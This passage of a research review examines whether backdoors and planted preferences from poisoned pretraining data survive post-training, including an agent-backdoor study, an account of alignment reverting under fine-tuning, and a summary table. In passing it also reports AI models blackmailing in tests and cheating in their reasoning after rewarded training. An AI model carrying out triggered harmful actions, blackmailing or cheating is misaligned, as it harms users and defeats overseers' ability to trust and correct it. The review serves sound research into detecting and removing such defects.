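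The two studies seem to disagree about whether planted preferences last. Zhang and colleagues found lasting effects, but in the later study, models several times smaller lost most of the effect. The studies used different post-training data, which may explain the disagreement. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence, so a few percentage points could be enough.

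### Backdoors in agents

Neither study used reinforcement learning, but Hu and colleagues did in their study of agents. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models, without any poisoned data, to carry out tasks by writing computer commands. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, preference tuning on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

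The planted behaviour was a harmful action that the agent would take only after a trigger. One type of trigger can occur naturally in a user's request, while the other appears only if an attacker inserts it into something the agent reads. The team gave each model about 1,000 test prompts and 32 attempts at each. These are the rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, per attempt | Inserted trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Inserted trigger, per attempt |
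|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rate over 32 attempts is a sensible measure of danger, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look much more reliable than it is on a single attempt. With the inserted trigger, the largest model took the harmful action in only 1.8% of attempts, and 10.5% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 44% would have done so, which means a minority of prompts must have produced the action repeatedly.

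The average rates rose with model size for both triggers, and the team suggests that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The preferences for companies, in contrast, faded more in larger models. But separate runs of the same model varied widely. With the natural trigger, the 1.7 billion parameter model's rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With the inserted trigger, the middle-sized model's range overlapped those of the smallest and largest models.

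Without a trigger, the post-trained models took the harmful action on none of 300 ordinary command tasks, and in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the trigger from the test prompts. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

Post-training made this backdoor more visible. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's average activation rate over 32 attempts in the 4 billion parameter model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then hardly changed. In one run the rate after pretraining was only 1.3%, yet all three runs ended above 87%. The base model had learned the association but not the chat format used in the test. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

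Hu and colleagues also tried smaller shares of poison in the 4 billion parameter model, using the inserted trigger and one run for each share. With 0.1% poison, the model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. This fell to 0.8% of prompts with 0.01% poison and was 1.4% with 0.0005%. Across all attempts, the model took the action 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07% of the time, respectively. The smallest share can hardly be more effective than one 20 times as large, so its higher rate is probably due to chance. The model never took the action on the same prompts without the trigger, which suggests that even the smallest share had some effect.

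That smallest dose, about 500,000 tokens, produced a barely detectable agent backdoor, while the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents produced a strong gibberish backdoor. The model with the agent backdoor had also been through post-training, but Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, planted with 1 million tokens, survived post-training. The most likely reason for the difference is that a specific harmful action is harder to plant than gibberish.

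The main experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more, because all three sizes of model saw the same 100 billion tokens. In a few extra runs, the team trained the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, the middle one on 40 billion and the largest on 100 billion. With 250 short poisoned documents, totaling only about 50,000 tokens, the backdoor never appeared at any size. With 50,000 documents and the inserted trigger, the backdoor rates over 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The count was the same in all three runs and the share was highest in the smallest model, so neither explains why the middle model's rate was so much higher. With one run per model and so much variation between runs, the results don't settle the question.

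The study also left out midtraining, and nobody knows whether this backdoor would survive that stage.

### Why post-training can miss a behaviour

Post-training changes a model only through the examples it contains, and a short calculation shows why some behaviours escape it. Let *g* be the direction in which a post-training example moves the model's parameters, and let *h* be the direction that would make the planted behaviour more likely. A small step of size *η* changes the log probability of the planted behaviour by about

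*η*(*g* · *h*).

If the example shows a good answer in the situation that brings out the planted behaviour, *g* points partly against *h*, so the product is negative and the behaviour becomes less likely. For an example about planning a holiday, *g* is probably almost at right angles to *h*, so the product is close to zero and thousands of such examples may barely affect the behaviour.

This fits with the gibberish backdoor surviving, since no post-training example contained its trigger. It only partly explains why the backdoor for harmful requests disappeared. The safety examples showed good answers to harmful requests, but they didn't contain the trigger either. Perhaps they made the model so likely to refuse that a weakly learned backdoor could no longer prevent it from refusing.

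Anthropic's work on blackmail shows the same problem without deliberate poisoning. Claude's chat-based safety training did not resemble the blackmail test. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller Claude model, misconduct on their tests fell only slightly and leveled off early in the run.

The team then added tool descriptions and varied system prompts to some of the chat tasks. The users' requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the misconduct tests still improved slightly faster. This is good evidence that safety training works better when its examples resemble, even superficially, the situation in which the model might misbehave.

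Training a model on one kind of dangerous situation may not improve its behavior in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes, more generally, that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, the other characters may survive post-training, and an unfamiliar situation might bring one of them out. This is roughly how Anthropic explains the blackmail.

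### Reverting to pretrained tendencies

Later training can also undo the effects of post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that when they fine-tuned post-trained models further, the models tended to return to the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. The benefits of post-training disappeared quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. This tendency, which the team calls elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

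Their explanation compares a model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In a language model, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness. If *D* is the size of a dataset and Δ is how far further training moves the model's predictions away from that dataset, the theory says that

*D* × Δ

is about the same for the pretraining data as for the post-training data. Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 130 times as large as its post-training text. A small disturbance should therefore move the model about 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

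The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all its datasets at once. This is a serious simplification, because the order of training matters greatly in practice. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, hostile documents added late in training did more harm than ten times as many spread throughout. The theory plausibly explains why good behaviour learned from a small dataset is fragile, but the figure of 130 isn't a reliable prediction for a real model.

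*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual fine-tuning examples. It argues that models revert most when the examples differ sharply from what the post-trained model would have predicted. It also cites the original experiments, in which models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

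*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the effects of safety training on AI agents survived later training to make them more helpful. The researchers acknowledge that earlier studies had mostly found that later training weakened safety, in some cases even when the later data was harmless. They suggest that safe and helpful behaviour overlap more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that avoids damaging a user's files, for example, is being both safe and helpful. A chatbot can be safe by refusing a harmful request, so training it to be more helpful may weaken its refusals.

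Because of reversion, bad pretraining text could affect an assistant's behavior again when a company fine-tunes it for its own purposes. For instance, Anthropic's documents about cheating visibly affected some models' reasoning only after later training rewarded cheating. The preferences for companies might return in a similar way, but the experiment ended after one round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether they would.

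### Which effects last

The table compares these results with those from earlier sections.

| Effect | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | General fine-tuning and preference tuning | Lasted, even at a share of 0.001% |
| Harmful action by an agent after a trigger | General post-training, including reinforcement learning | Lasted at 0.1%, barely detectable or absent at 0.01% and below |
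| Harmful answers after a trigger | Safety training | No measurable effect left |
| Switching to German after a trigger | More clean pretraining, or fine-tuning against the switch | Faded slowly with clean text, mostly removed by fine-tuning |
| Preference for a company | Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly removed in the largest models |
| Harmful choices after hostile documents late in training | Fine-tuning and preference tuning | Weakened, but still worse than without the documents |
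| Harmful choices after hostile documents throughout training | The same | Reversed, with better behaviour than without the documents |
| Toxic writing after training on 4chan posts | Steering or preference tuning | Reversed, with less toxicity than in the clean model |
| Prejudice against a dialect | Training on human feedback | Lasted, though explicit statements improved |

Backdoors have the strongest record of surviving general post-training, because the post-training examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. Once a developer knows what a backdoor does, a small amount of targeted training can mostly remove it.

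Later training can more easily weaken changes in default behaviour, because ordinary conversations and safety examples are more likely to bring them out. Dialect prejudice is the clearest exception. People who rate a model's answers can easily see an insult to Black people, but they would notice dialect prejudice only if they compared the model's judgements of two speakers who said the same thing in different dialects. Human feedback probably gave the model few examples that could correct it.

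The lasting changes in default behaviour also came from large amounts of text or from patterns throughout the training data. Hundreds of thousands of planted tokens were enough to leave a backdoor that was still detectable after post-training, but no experiment in the table found that a few hundred documents changed an assistant's default behaviour after post-training.
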